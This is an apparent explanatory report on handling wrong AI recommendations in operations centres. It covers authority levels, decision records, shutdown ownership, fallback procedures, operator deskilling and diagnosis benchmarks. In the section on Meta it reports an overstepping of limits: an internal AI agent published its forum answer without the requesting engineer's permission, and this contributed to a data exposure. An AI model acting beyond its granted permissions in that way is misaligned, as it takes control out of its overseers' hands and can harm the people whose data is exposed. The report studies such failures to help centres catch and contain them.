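# Handling failed AI recommendations in operations centres: detection, escalation and post-incident review

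## What an AI-assisted operations centre does and what counts as a failed recommendation

An operations centre is a staffed room or team that monitors a live system and acts to keep it working. The system may be a telephone network, a cloud service, a company's computers under attack, a regional power grid or a city's ambulance service. Its operators have long worked from dashboards, alarms and written procedures. Many now also have an AI system that uses the same data to recommend what to do. In this report, a recommendation is any AI output meant to guide an operational decision: a diagnosis, a priority, a proposed action or a proposal to do nothing.

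When a recommendation is wrong, someone has to notice the error, tell the right people, stop others from following the advice, find out how it came about and change whatever produced it. This work is separate from repairing the system that the recommendation concerned.

### From alert to outcome

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in the running of online services, gives an example of a typical incident. A company releases a new version of its payment service that keeps data ready in memory, in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills, and the program stalls repeatedly while it tries to free space. Payments slow down, the checkout retries them, and the retries add traffic that slows everything further. Eventually response times break the service-level objective, the company's target for its own service.

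All of this leaves traces in the telemetry, the measurements, logs and request records that the service produces as it runs. An alert fires on the response time, which is an indirect symptom of the faulty release. The abandoned orders are the impact. The AI system then begins its diagnosis. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in network and cloud operations, sets out the steps for a very similar incident. The system retrieves recent changes, looks up who owns the service and runs a few queries chosen to distinguish between rival explanations. It then proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. Under the survey's scheme, any change to the live service must still pass policy checks and go to a small part of operations first, with automatic withdrawal if results worsen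 (a canary release).

The operator now accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. Judging the outcome too early can mislead a centre about the quality of the advice. Suppose the AI system has recommended a restart. This empties the memory, so response times recover for a while and an operator watching the graph could reasonably conclude that the advice was good, but the fault is still there. A rollback to the previous version removes the fault. Even then, Zhao and colleagues count the service as recovered only when both the response times and the queues behind them are back at an acceptable level.

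Different kinds of centre follow this same path. In network and cloud operations, the push towards AI comes largely from the number of alerts. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) quotes Venkat Ramakrishnan, president of the vendor NeuBird, as saying that some customers were receiving millions of alerts a day when they signed on. NeuBird's product has an AI agent coordinate the response, a job normally done by a human incident commander, and brings people in when it needs their judgment. These are the vendor's claims, made in event coverage by a paid media partner. In security operations centres, analysts use language models to group and summarise alerts before deciding which to investigate. Power-grid control rooms use machine-learning forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output. Some emergency dispatch centres use speech recognition to transcribe or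 translate calls as they happen.

### How much the AI system may do alone

How a wrong recommendation causes damage depends on the AI system's authority level, which is the strongest action it may take without a new human decision. Zhao and colleagues define five levels.

| Level | What the AI system may do | What people still do | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score, classify or rank data that people supply | Interpret the result and act | Valid data; confidence scores that match actual accuracy |
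| L1, copilot | Retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend | Select the evidence and carry out every action | Citations, sources, stated uncertainty |
| L2, read-only investigator | Choose and run its own queries, one after another | Approve conclusions and make every change | Read-only tools, query budgets, an audit trail, a rule for stopping |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepare a limited action, or execute one that a person has explicitly approved | Authorise the change | Checks beforehand, a preview, approval, rollback |
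| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and execute reversible actions from a list that people approved in advance | Set the policy and review exceptions | Limits on each action, canary releases, checks afterwards, an off switch |

The level describes a system's permissions and behaviour. A very capable model that only writes summaries is at L1, while a crude controller that restarts failed machines on its own has more authority.

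Zhao and colleagues then audited 22 operational systems that use language models, classifying each by the behaviour its evaluators had tested rather than what its designers intended. Fourteen only advise (L1), six investigate without changing anything (L2), none is at L3, and two can act within fixed limits (L4). One of the two, Nissist, follows troubleshooting guides, executing the steps its tools support and leaving the rest to on-call engineers. The evidence for it is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. The other, STRATUS, can repair a service and undo its own changes, but its developers have shown this only on interactive benchmarks. Neither has been tested in a controlled comparison in live production, which is the only kind of evidence that would establish that they improve recovery.

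The count covers published research up to August 2026 and excludes claims that appear only in marketing, so it leaves out commercial products such as NeuBird's. Companies may well have deployed more than researchers have tested. Still, Bilal and colleagues, drawing on a different body of literature, report much the same pattern, with fairly strong evidence for reading and diagnosis and much thinner evidence for systems that come close to changing anything.

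At L1 and L2, a wrong recommendation does harm only if a person follows it or leaves a fault alone because of it. The operator is the last check, and the technical logs will record an ordinary human action without the advice behind it, unless someone has arranged to store that too. At L4, the mistaken diagnosis and the change to the live system can happen at the same time.

### Service incidents and recommendation failures

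A service incident and a recommendation failure can each happen without the other. A service incident is a problem in the operated system itself. Zhao and colleagues define an incident as an interval in which service behaviour violates an operational objective or credibly threatens to. A recommendation fails if it was wrong, missing, late or unsupported, given what could have been known at the time.

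In the earlier payment service example, if the AI system correctly identifies the new release as the cause and the operator rolls it back within minutes, there has been a service incident but the advice was sound. Advice may also be sound when it names no cause. If the fault lies inside an outside provider's network and the centre receives no telemetry from there, the AI system is right to report that the evidence cannot separate the remaining explanations and to hand the case to a person. Zhao and colleagues argue that evaluators should score such an escalation as a correct outcome.

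Suppose the AI system recommends restarting a healthy database, and the operator sees that it is healthy and declines. Customers notice nothing, but the recommendation still failed, and a tired colleague might accept the same advice the next night. A centre that opens an inquiry only when customers suffer will never examine this case, even though such cases are the least harmful to learn from.

When a failed recommendation coincides with a service incident, the bad advice may have caused the incident or only prolonged it. The two can also end at different times. Engineers may restore payments at 10:40, but the faulty advice stays available to other operators until somebody withdraws it.

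The words "given what could have been known at the time" are meant to exclude hindsight. Almost any early diagnosis looks poor a day later, when the logs are complete and the cause is known. A fair review compares the recommendation with the telemetry, documents and change records that were available when the AI system issued it. This standard also counts against a confident diagnosis that had no evidence behind it when the operator received it, even if it later proved correct.

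Six types of failure cover most of what a centre will meet:

- Wrong diagnosis. The AI system names something other than the real cause. Retries and queues make this easy, since a component that suffers from a fault can look more abnormal than the one where the fault began. In the payment example the checkout, with its flood of retries, is the obvious false suspect.
- Missed problem. A real fault develops while the AI system produces nothing, or advises that nothing needs doing. It may also file the alert under some other incident, where nobody looks for it.
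- Late advice. The recommendation is right but reaches the operator after the decision had to be made.
- Outdated knowledge. The advice rests on a command, a procedure or a dependency that was once correct and no longer is. A mismatch of software versions, or a document that nobody has checked for a long time, is the usual sign.
- Claim without evidence. The AI system offers a plausible cause that nobody can trace to any telemetry. Right answers can hide this: on one benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, accuracy was 76.0% for naming the right service but 61.5% when the path to it also had to check out.
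- Harmful action. The proposed step would make matters worse. This can follow from a perfectly good diagnosis, for instance when the rollback is to a version that cannot read data written since the release.

The types overlap. A single recommendation can easily involve both outdated knowledge and harmful action, for example, because the first is a cause of bad advice and the second is a result of following it. It makes sense to record both because they need different repairs. Somebody has to correct the old document, and somebody else may have to limit the dangerous action, regardless of why it was proposed.

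### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

In the same month, two companies each publicly reported a failure in which an engineer with access to live systems followed wrong advice from an AI system. Neither failure is known to have happened in an operations centre in the strict sense.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week. In one of them, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their account information for six hours. Fortune (2026) cites more than 22,000 user reports to the outage tracker Downdetector for an outage with the same symptoms in early March. Amazon used its weekly retail technology meeting on Tuesday 10 March for what it called a "deep dive" into the outages.

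The dispute is about what the documents for that meeting contained. According to the Financial Times, which saw two versions, an early draft listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of the previous year, and someone removed the reference before the meeting. CNBC obtained a staff note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's foundations, acknowledged that the company had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI. He also announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

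Amazon responded in a public post that the outages were separate and unrelated, and that the meeting was routine. It said only one incident involved AI tools, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. According to Amazon, no incident involved AI-written code or Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division. GeekWire reported that AWS had already disputed a Financial Times report linking AI coding tools to at least two AWS outages. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools, and said it had fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

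The post's most contested claim is about the cause of the only incident that involved an AI tool. Amazon says "the cause was unrelated to AI" and that its systems had allowed "an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, mocked the distinction between writing bad code and giving bad advice.

By Amazon's account, a wiki page went out of date, an AI tool drew wrong advice from it, an engineer followed the advice, and nothing in the surrounding systems limited the effect. Amazon identifies the missing limits as the cause. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain on which an operator could have acted, which would be the outdated wiki page or, at the latest, the wrong advice. They also allow that several conditions can jointly produce an incident, which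 seems to describe this case better. The advice was a recommendation failure of the outdated-knowledge type, and the missing limits turned it into a large service incident.

Amazon's post does not give the wording of the advice or the change the engineer made. It also does not identify the incident, so the public record does not connect the advice to the six-hour outage, although Roytburg's headline links the two.

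### Meta's forum answer, March 2026

At Meta, an AI agent gave wrong advice in a reply on an internal forum. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which follows the original report by The Information, and NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* describe the same sequence of events. An employee posted a technical question, and a second engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without asking that engineer's permission. The employee acted on the answer, which made large amounts of company and user-related data available to engineers who were not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours according to NDTV and over two hours according to ITPro.

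Meta rated the event "Sev 1", its second-highest severity. Amazon's Sev 1 is its highest, so the two labels are not equivalent. Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, because a footer on the post disclosed it and the employee's own reply in the thread showed that they knew. Clayton also said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the exposure would not have happened had the engineer "known better" or made other checks.

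Clayton is right that a person made the change, but this explanation leaves out the agent's unapproved post. The second engineer, who had asked for the analysis, might have read it, doubted it and kept it private, but the agent published it directly. It reached an employee who needed help with the subject and was therefore badly placed to spot the error. The footer usefully identified the kind of source that had answered, but gave the employee no way to test the answer. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach because it "just needed a human to trust its output".

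The agent was a copilot that could not change the data, but it could share a recommendation with the whole forum, which it should not have been allowed to do. A centre that sets authority levels therefore has to consider who receives the AI's output as well as which systems the AI can change.

### The stages of an incident

Operations centres already have an established order of work for service incidents, and it also applies to failed recommendations. One widely used version is Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), arranges the work under six functions. The organisation prepares by setting policy (Govern), understanding its risks (Identify) and putting safeguards in place (Protect). It responds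 by finding and analysing the problem (Detect), acting on it (Respond) and restoring what it affected (Recover). A further activity, Improvement, runs alongside all six functions and collects lessons from each.

The 2012 edition had a simpler cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that this cycle suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and responders usually finished within a day or two, so a review at the end was soon enough. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they want people to share lessons as soon as they have them.

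NIST wrote the guide for cybersecurity, and the Meta exposure fits its definition of an incident much better than a needless database restart does. But the stages are general enough to apply to both, and Nelson and colleagues encourage organisations to use whichever model suits them. For a failed recommendation, Detect means noticing that the advice was wrong. Respond covers telling the right people and withdrawing the advice, and Recover covers undoing what operators did because of it. Improvement is especially important here because a bad recommendation can recur for a different operator within minutes, long before any formal review.

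### An invented centre

The later steps use the example of a hypothetical centre that runs an online payment service like the one above. Its AI system investigates and advises but changes nothing, which puts it at L2. The system issues 1,000 recommendations a week, of which 40 are wrong. Operators reject 100, including 25 of the 40 wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators accept | 885 | 15 | 900 |
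| Operators reject | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The operators' catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that they reject before acting, is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. Their checking lowers the share of wrong recommendations from 4% of those the AI system issues to about 1.7% of those they act on. However, three in four of the recommendations they reject are right.

That leaves 15 wrong recommendations a week that operators accept, roughly two a day. Some will only waste an operator's time, but one may lead to an incident like the one involving the Amazon wiki page. During the week, staff know which recommendations they accepted and which they rejected, but they find out which were right only later, and often only if someone checks. A reviewer picking accepted recommendations at random would have to read about 60 to find one of the 15.

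The table also omits faults for which the AI system produced no output. If the system marks a real fault as harmless, that counts among the 40 because it is a recommendation to do nothing. The centre can find a missing output only by starting from the service incident and asking what the AI system should have raised.

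## What must be in place beforehand: records, owners and a way to work without the AI

If one of the 15 wrong recommendations that the hypothetical centre accepts each week causes trouble, staff will want to know what data the AI system used, what the operator saw and who may switch the system off. They can answer these questions quickly only if someone has prepared for them. Saul (2025), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, draws this lesson from helping AWS customers through security incidents. Saul warns that staff won't have evidence that nobody collected beforehand, and that those who improvise containment can do more damage than the attacker.

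### What published guidance covers

Most guidance on preparing for AI incidents is about attacks. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, lists declining accuracy and unexpected outputs among the incident types in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). But the framework's triage begins by confirming a security incident, and its detailed procedures deal mainly with attacks such as poisoned training data. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an article by Deloitte Italy staff for the Cloud Security Alliance, defines an AI security incident as a compromise through an AI-specific attack, which would exclude a failure caused by an outdated wiki page.

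Yet attackers seem to cause few AI incidents. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports an analysis of 169 incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% were unintentional. The sample is old and includes only incidents reported in the public media, but the imbalance is large.

NIST has begun to address the gap. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) separate attacks on AI systems from misuse and malfunction, and propose a workstream for each. For malfunctions, they plan to focus on harm to national security and public safety, so a needless restart at a payment company would probably be out of scope.

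### The decision record

A decision record is the stored account of one recommendation. Meghnagi and colleagues say it should contain at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls, queries to the retrieval system and the user's identity. CoSAI's list adds the model version, the retrieved documents, a confidence score and an identifier that links the steps of a case. Neither list includes the operator's decision or whether the recommendation proved right, so a centre that stored only these items could not calculate its catch rate.

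The table below adds the missing fields, with entries for one night at the invented centre. A new release of the payment service, version 4.2, is filling up memory and slowing down the checkout.

| Field | Question it answers later | Entry for the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Which service incident was this, and what data existed by then? | Case 3127, slow checkout; alert 02:10, recommendation 02:14 |
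| Model and prompt versions | Did a change to the AI system cause the error? | Model build of 3 September; prompt version 18 |
| Tool and knowledge-base versions | Was a tool faulty or a document outdated, and which other cases used it? | Query tool 2.6; restart guide, last checked 14 months earlier |
| Evidence retrieved | Did the evidence support the diagnosis? | Checkout retries rising sharply; payment release 4.2 live since 01:40 |
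| Queries that returned nothing | Was there no problem, or no data? | Payment service memory, 01:40 to 02:14: no data, collector offline |
| Text and confidence shown | What did the operator have to go on? | "Checkout is overloaded. Restart it." Confidence 86% |
| Operator's action and reason | Did the human check work, and if not, why? | Accepted at 02:16: "same as last week" |
| Later outcome | Was the advice right? | Slow again by 02:25; a colleague rolled back release 4.2 at 02:51; wrong diagnosis, confirmed next day |

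This failure happened largely because the AI system queried the payment service's memory use, received no data and concluded that the checkout was at fault. Zhao and colleagues recommend storing, for every query, the hypothesis it tests, its time range, the source version and whether the returned data was complete. A reviewer can then tell whether an empty result means there was nothing to find or that telemetry was missing. Here the collector was offline, so the AI system had no grounds for ruling out the payment service, and its recommendation was already unsupported at 02:14, before anyone knew the true cause.

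The centre needs the exact text of the AI's output because the model may never produce it again. CoSAI points out that a model will generally not give identical outputs for identical inputs, so Meghnagi and colleagues want investigators to reconstruct events from logs instead of relying on a second run. Version numbers narrow the search for a cause but are of limited use once a vendor has withdrawn the model.

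The outcome field also affects future advice. Zhao and colleagues warn that an AI system with access to past incidents can retrieve an incorrect diagnosis and use it to support its next diagnosis. Case 3127 would have looked like a successful restart at 02:20, when response times were briefly back to normal. The centre should keep a case out of the knowledge base until someone has confirmed its outcome.

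### What the record costs

Each record should hold a copy of whatever the queries returned, not just links to the telemetry, because the links stop working when the monitoring system deletes its old data. Storage is the smallest cost. If each record takes up 5 megabytes, the invented centre's 1,000 recommendations a week add about 260 gigabytes a year.

Personal data is harder to handle, since prompts and logs from a payment service can easily contain customers' details. Meghnagi and colleagues advise treating the logs as an archive of sensitive data, with strict access controls, time limits and masking where feasible. CoSAI wants organisations to decide on retention rules when they design the system.

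Saul suggests keeping logs for at least the mean time the organisation takes to detect an incident. This seems too short for failed recommendations. If a failure took longer than average to find, its earliest records would already have been deleted, and these failures have had the most time to affect other decisions. The longest detection time so far is a safer guide, although the law may set its own minimum.

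Keeping the record also takes operators' time. Spending ten seconds entering a reason for each recommendation takes nearly three hours a week across the invented centre. Asking for reasons only when operators reject a recommendation would reduce this to 17 minutes, but there would be no record of why operators accepted the 15 wrong recommendations.

Finally, the record shows how often each operator disagrees with the AI system and how quickly they decide. If operators expect managers to use this in appraisals, they have an incentive to enter a defensible reason instead of the real one, or to accept doubtful advice because that is easier to defend. Few people would give their manager "Same as last week" as a reason, though it is a useful answer. Meghnagi and colleagues discuss the privacy of prompts but not this effect. One solution is to show named records only to reviewers and give managers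 totals, under a written rule that staff agree to before logging starts.

### Who owns which decision

Brennen argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. Saul wants the plan to list the containment options for each component, what each would cost the business and who has the authority to accept that cost. In CoSAI's sample matrix of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer carries it out and the legal team advises. This arrangement could be too slow at night, when the engineer may be asleep.

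Meghnagi and colleagues list at least four owners of an AI incident: the security operations centre, the AI platform team, the application owner and the privacy or legal office. They say an organisation should settle ownership in advance but do not recommend a particular arrangement. None of this guidance compares the results of different arrangements, so the choice depends on what each group knows and what it stands to lose.

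The operations team is on duty at all hours and sees the consequences of a failure first, but it may be unable to tell a faulty model from a faulty document and may hesitate to switch off a tool it relies on for much of its work. The AI platform team can compare versions and rerun old cases. But it may work office hours, and if the company judges it by how much people use the AI system, it has a reason to treat each failure as a one-off. A joint group has both kinds of knowledge but is slow to assemble, and its members may each assume that someone else will act.

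It therefore makes sense to divide ownership by decision. The invented centre does it like this:

| Decision | Owner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the AI system off | Shift lead, without further approval | Always on duty |
| Content of the knowledge base | Operations procedures manager | Knows when a procedure changes |
| Contact with the vendor | AI platform engineer on call | Can supply versions and example cases |
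| Restart | Head of operations, using test results from the AI platform team | Operations bears the risk of a second failure |

Each document in the knowledge base needs an owner, and so does the knowledge base as a whole. Zhao and colleagues recommend that each procedure list the services and versions it applies to, its owner, its preconditions and when it was last validated. These details would have flagged the restart guide in case 3127, and possibly the wiki page in Amazon's incident.

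The vendor is responsible for less than a centre might hope. CoSAI makes the vendor responsible for the robustness of the model, its built-in safeguards and the servers it runs on. The centre, as the customer, is responsible for prompts, context, filtering in the application and detecting incidents. In case 3127, the offline collector and the old guide were both the centre's responsibility.

Restarting the AI calls for more evidence than switching it off, because an unnecessary shutdown mostly wastes time, while a premature restart exposes every operator to the bad advice again. Zhao and colleagues recommend returning a system to shadow mode, where it runs on live cases without affecting operations, if unsupported actions increase or the telemetry changes. They recommend keeping it there until tests on past cases and a canary release support its return.

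### Working without the AI system

Fallback mode is the practised way of working with the AI system switched off or restricted. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* asks for a written manual procedure for every critical process that depends on an AI agent. Each procedure should include the conditions for starting it, step-by-step instructions, the necessary credentials, main and backup contacts, expected completion times and the criteria for returning to the AI system. AWS recommends offline copies, because in its view the most dangerous mistake is to store these procedures on the infrastructure that has failed.

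AWS gives two example triggers for fallback mode: an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, or a complete loss of the agent infrastructure for five minutes. These work when an AI system has visibly stopped working. If the invented centre's system went from 4% wrong recommendations to 20%, it would still answer promptly and neither trigger would fire. The shift lead therefore needs permission to start fallback mode on suspicion.

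The number of staff needed to work without the AI system depends on how much work it saves. If an operator takes 15 minutes longer to investigate a case alone, 1,000 cases a week add 250 hours of work, or about one and a half extra people on duty around the clock. This average understates the need during a large service incident, when cases arrive in clusters. A centre without these extra people has to decide in advance which alerts can wait.

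Without the AI, grouping alerts is likely to suffer first. Operators can still read a graph, but they will struggle to see that 300 alerts have one cause, and the queue will grow while they sort them. Looking up recent changes and service owners will also take longer. If only the AI's diagnoses are faulty, the centre can hide them and keep the grouping.

AWS recommends that operators talk through the procedures every quarter and carry them out in a non-production environment twice a year. The talks reveal outdated steps, while the drills also reveal steps that do not work. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* gives the usual reasons for failure, including contact lists that name people who have changed jobs. But a test environment without the normal volume of alerts will not show whether there are enough staff. To test this, the centre can hide the AI system's output from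 operators during a quiet live shift while one colleague watches the output and steps in if necessary.

### Losing the model provider

Many centres will use a model that another company runs. incident.io's *How do you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?* (2026), a webinar notice from a vendor of incident-management software, lists three ways such a provider can fail its customers: the service can go down, the provider can limit the number of requests, or the model's behaviour can change. The notice describes the results as incidents "nobody has a runbook for". This claim is plausible, although it is part of a sales pitch.

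This needs its own rehearsal because the shift lead did not choose the moment and cannot end the outage. The same cloud failure could also take down the payment service and the AI system together, just when cases are most numerous. The centre should practise each of the three failures separately:

- For an outage, it blocks access to the provider and measures how long operators take to switch to manual work.
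- For a limit on requests, it delays the answers and checks whether operators wait too long for them.
- For a change in behaviour, it runs a different model on past cases and checks whether anyone notices that the advice has become worse.

A backup model from a second provider helps with the first two. The centre has to test it beforehand on the same past cases, or staff won't know how good its advice is.

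### Keeping manual skill

Fallback mode depends on operators still being able to diagnose faults themselves. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the ordinary work that keeps operators able to handle abnormal conditions. She was also concerned about the next generation, because the people then monitoring automated systems had once operated them by hand, and the systems were "riding on their skills". *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies this passage to security analysts.

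*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows mathematically how a better AI system could leave an organisation with less human skill at finding errors. In the model, the organisation finds errors using both human skill, *K*, and an automated checker with precision *G*. The probability of missing an error while the checker works is *m*, and the central condition is ∂²*m*/∂*K*∂*G* > 0. More skill always lowers *m*, but each extra unit lowers it by less when the checker is more precise, so the organisation invests less in skill.

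In their numerical example, which uses assumed values rather than observations, staff and the least precise checker together find 86.8% of errors, while staff and the most precise checker find 99.3%. When the checker first fails, staff who worked with a less precise one find 75.0% of errors, but staff who worked with the most precise one find only 21.5%. If this last group accepts false alarms in 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, they find 50.6% of errors without new training. This suggests that operators in fallback mode should ask for a second opinion sooner than usual.

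The field evidence is mixed, and the most direct studies come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' performance did not decline significantly.

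Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, not a significant change. This weakens the Polish result but does not refute it, because the data are still consistent with a fall to about 23%. The AI had also not improved these doctors' results, so they may never have come to rely on it.

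A study of programmers may be more relevant to operations centres. Shen and Tamkin (2026), as *Brainrot* (2026) reports, studied 52 novice software engineers and found that those with AI help were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code, especially if they used the help passively. Because these engineers were still learning the skill rather than losing expertise they already had, the study suggests that new operators need practice without the AI system before they work with it.

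In its business continuity guidance, AWS recognises that operators may no longer have the skill to take over and asks for fallback systems and staff, but it does not explain how to maintain that skill. Gan and Gan describe specific rules in older industries. In the United States, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the preceding 90 days.

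Such rules count practice, which is easier to measure than skill. The invented centre can measure both by using its decision records as exercises. Every quarter, each operator diagnoses 20 past cases, including some that the AI system got wrong, without seeing its advice. The centre then compares the operator's answers with the confirmed outcomes.

If the scores fall, the centre has to respond early, because training takes time to work. Gan and Gan calculate that if staff lose 10% of their skill per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, staff must start about 37% above the required level to avoid falling below it.

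## Detecting wrong recommendations

Case 3127 was detected because the checkout slowed down again nine minutes after the operator accepted the restart. Many wrong recommendations leave no such sign. The AI system answers promptly, the text reads well and no error message appears. A centre therefore has to look for them, and how much effort it should spend depends on how often its AI system is wrong.

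### How often diagnosis assistants err

Researchers test how well an AI system diagnoses faults by giving it the telemetry from a fault whose cause they already know and asking it to name the cause. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 335 failures and more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry from telecom, banking and market systems, and scored only the final answer. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that trace errors in data pipelines, reports that even strong models solve well under half of these cases.

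The successor, OpenRCA 2.0, has 500 cases and also records how each fault spread from service to service, which allows stricter scoring of the same answers. Accuracy falls from 76.0% for naming a correct service to 61.5% when the path must also be verified, so about one in five of the answers that named a correct service lacked a verified path. Zhao and colleagues report a further drop to 20.7% when the answer must include every cause. A centre that repairs only the named cause may therefore leave another one in place.

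ORCA-bench has 1,079 on-call tasks on a live test system, where the AI can use code as well as telemetry. Zhao and colleagues cite its finding that AI systems invented causes in 40% of cases at worst.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores, based on 90 cases from eight public datasets. The researchers ran each model in up to three ways. Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, writes its own code to analyse the telemetry. The SQL agent queries the telemetry as a database. In the single-call method, the model receives a prepared package of evidence and answers once. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the first cause named was correct.

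| Model | Codex | SQL agent | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.0 | 84.1 | 74.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7 | not run | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6 | 78.9 | 75.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 74.4 | 64.4 | 57.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not run | 71.1 | 60.0 |

The top three Codex scores are too close to rank. Five published agents built specifically for diagnosis did worse, averaging between 16% and 53% on the cheaper models.

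Even the best combination is wrong in about one case in eight. Accuracy also depends on how precise the answer has to be. Averaged over two of the cheaper models, Codex was right in 81.4% of cases where the cause was a whole service, 72.5% where it was a single running copy of a service and 63.6% where it was a machine. These differences matter for advice such as a restart, which has to be applied to the right service, copy or machine.

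The invented centre's AI system is wrong only 4% of the time. Many of its 1,000 weekly recommendations are for routine tasks, such as closing duplicate alerts, whereas every benchmark case is a real fault with an unknown cause.

### Why these scores may not carry over

In most benchmark cases, somebody caused the fault on purpose with a testing tool and recorded what they did as the correct answer. Such a fault usually starts at a known moment in a system that was healthy just before. Zhao and colleagues point out that live faults are often different because they may develop gradually, overlap with one another, follow from a policy change or begin at an outside provider.

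Screening widens the gap between test cases and the incidents a centre faces. Bi and colleagues examined 542 cases and kept 348. They dropped 69 because the system was already behaving abnormally before the fault, 56 because neither a judge model nor an automatic check found any evidence of the fault, and others because they involved several faults. These rules make the scoring fair, but a centre still has to handle such incidents. In case 3127, the collector for the payment service was offline, so the decisive evidence was missing.

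Some benchmarks are also easier than they look. Bi and colleagues cite audits, including *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which simple rules scored highly on some public datasets. This can happen when the injected fault makes the faulty service show the most obvious symptom. In the payment example, the obvious symptom was at the checkout but the fault was elsewhere.

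Reports of real incidents avoid the injection problem, but they are written with hindsight. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses public reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub. Engineers wrote the reports after solving the incidents, so Tran and colleagues had to remove sentences that gave away the cause. They also left out three companies because most of the companies' reports described causes and remedies in too little detail. The collection therefore leans towards incidents that engineers understood and documented well.

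A centre has to measure its own AI system's error rate, because benchmark results may not match it. The system could do better than the benchmarks suggest, since it may have access to recent changes and the same faults may recur. Results also vary between systems. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, criticise the common practice of ranking methods by one accuracy figure pooled over several systems, because the method that ranks first overall may not be the best choice for a particular system.

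### Checks before action

Before anyone acts on a recommendation, an operator or a program can check four things:

- Does each claim link to a record?
- Does any record contradict it?
- Are its sources current?
- Do the preconditions for the proposed action hold?

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what such checks should look for. The study covers 5,000 diagnostic runs by AI agents and classifies the errors in all 154 failed runs of one agent, 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen3.5-Plus. The table shows six of the twelve error types, each with a check that could expose it. A single run can contain several errors.

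| Error | Sonnet | Qwen | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison with a healthy period | 26% | 52% | Look at the same signal before the incident |
| No test of the claimed link between two services | 54% | 68% | Find a record of a failing call between them |
| Treating missing or flat data as a sign of health | 30% | 44% | Label every empty query "no data" |
| Trusting the loudest symptom | 42% | 33% | Look for what made that service misbehave |
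| Misreading what the telemetry means | 86% | 62% | Have someone who knows the service read it |
| Keeping an early theory despite contrary evidence | 28% | 35% | Search for records that the theory cannot explain |

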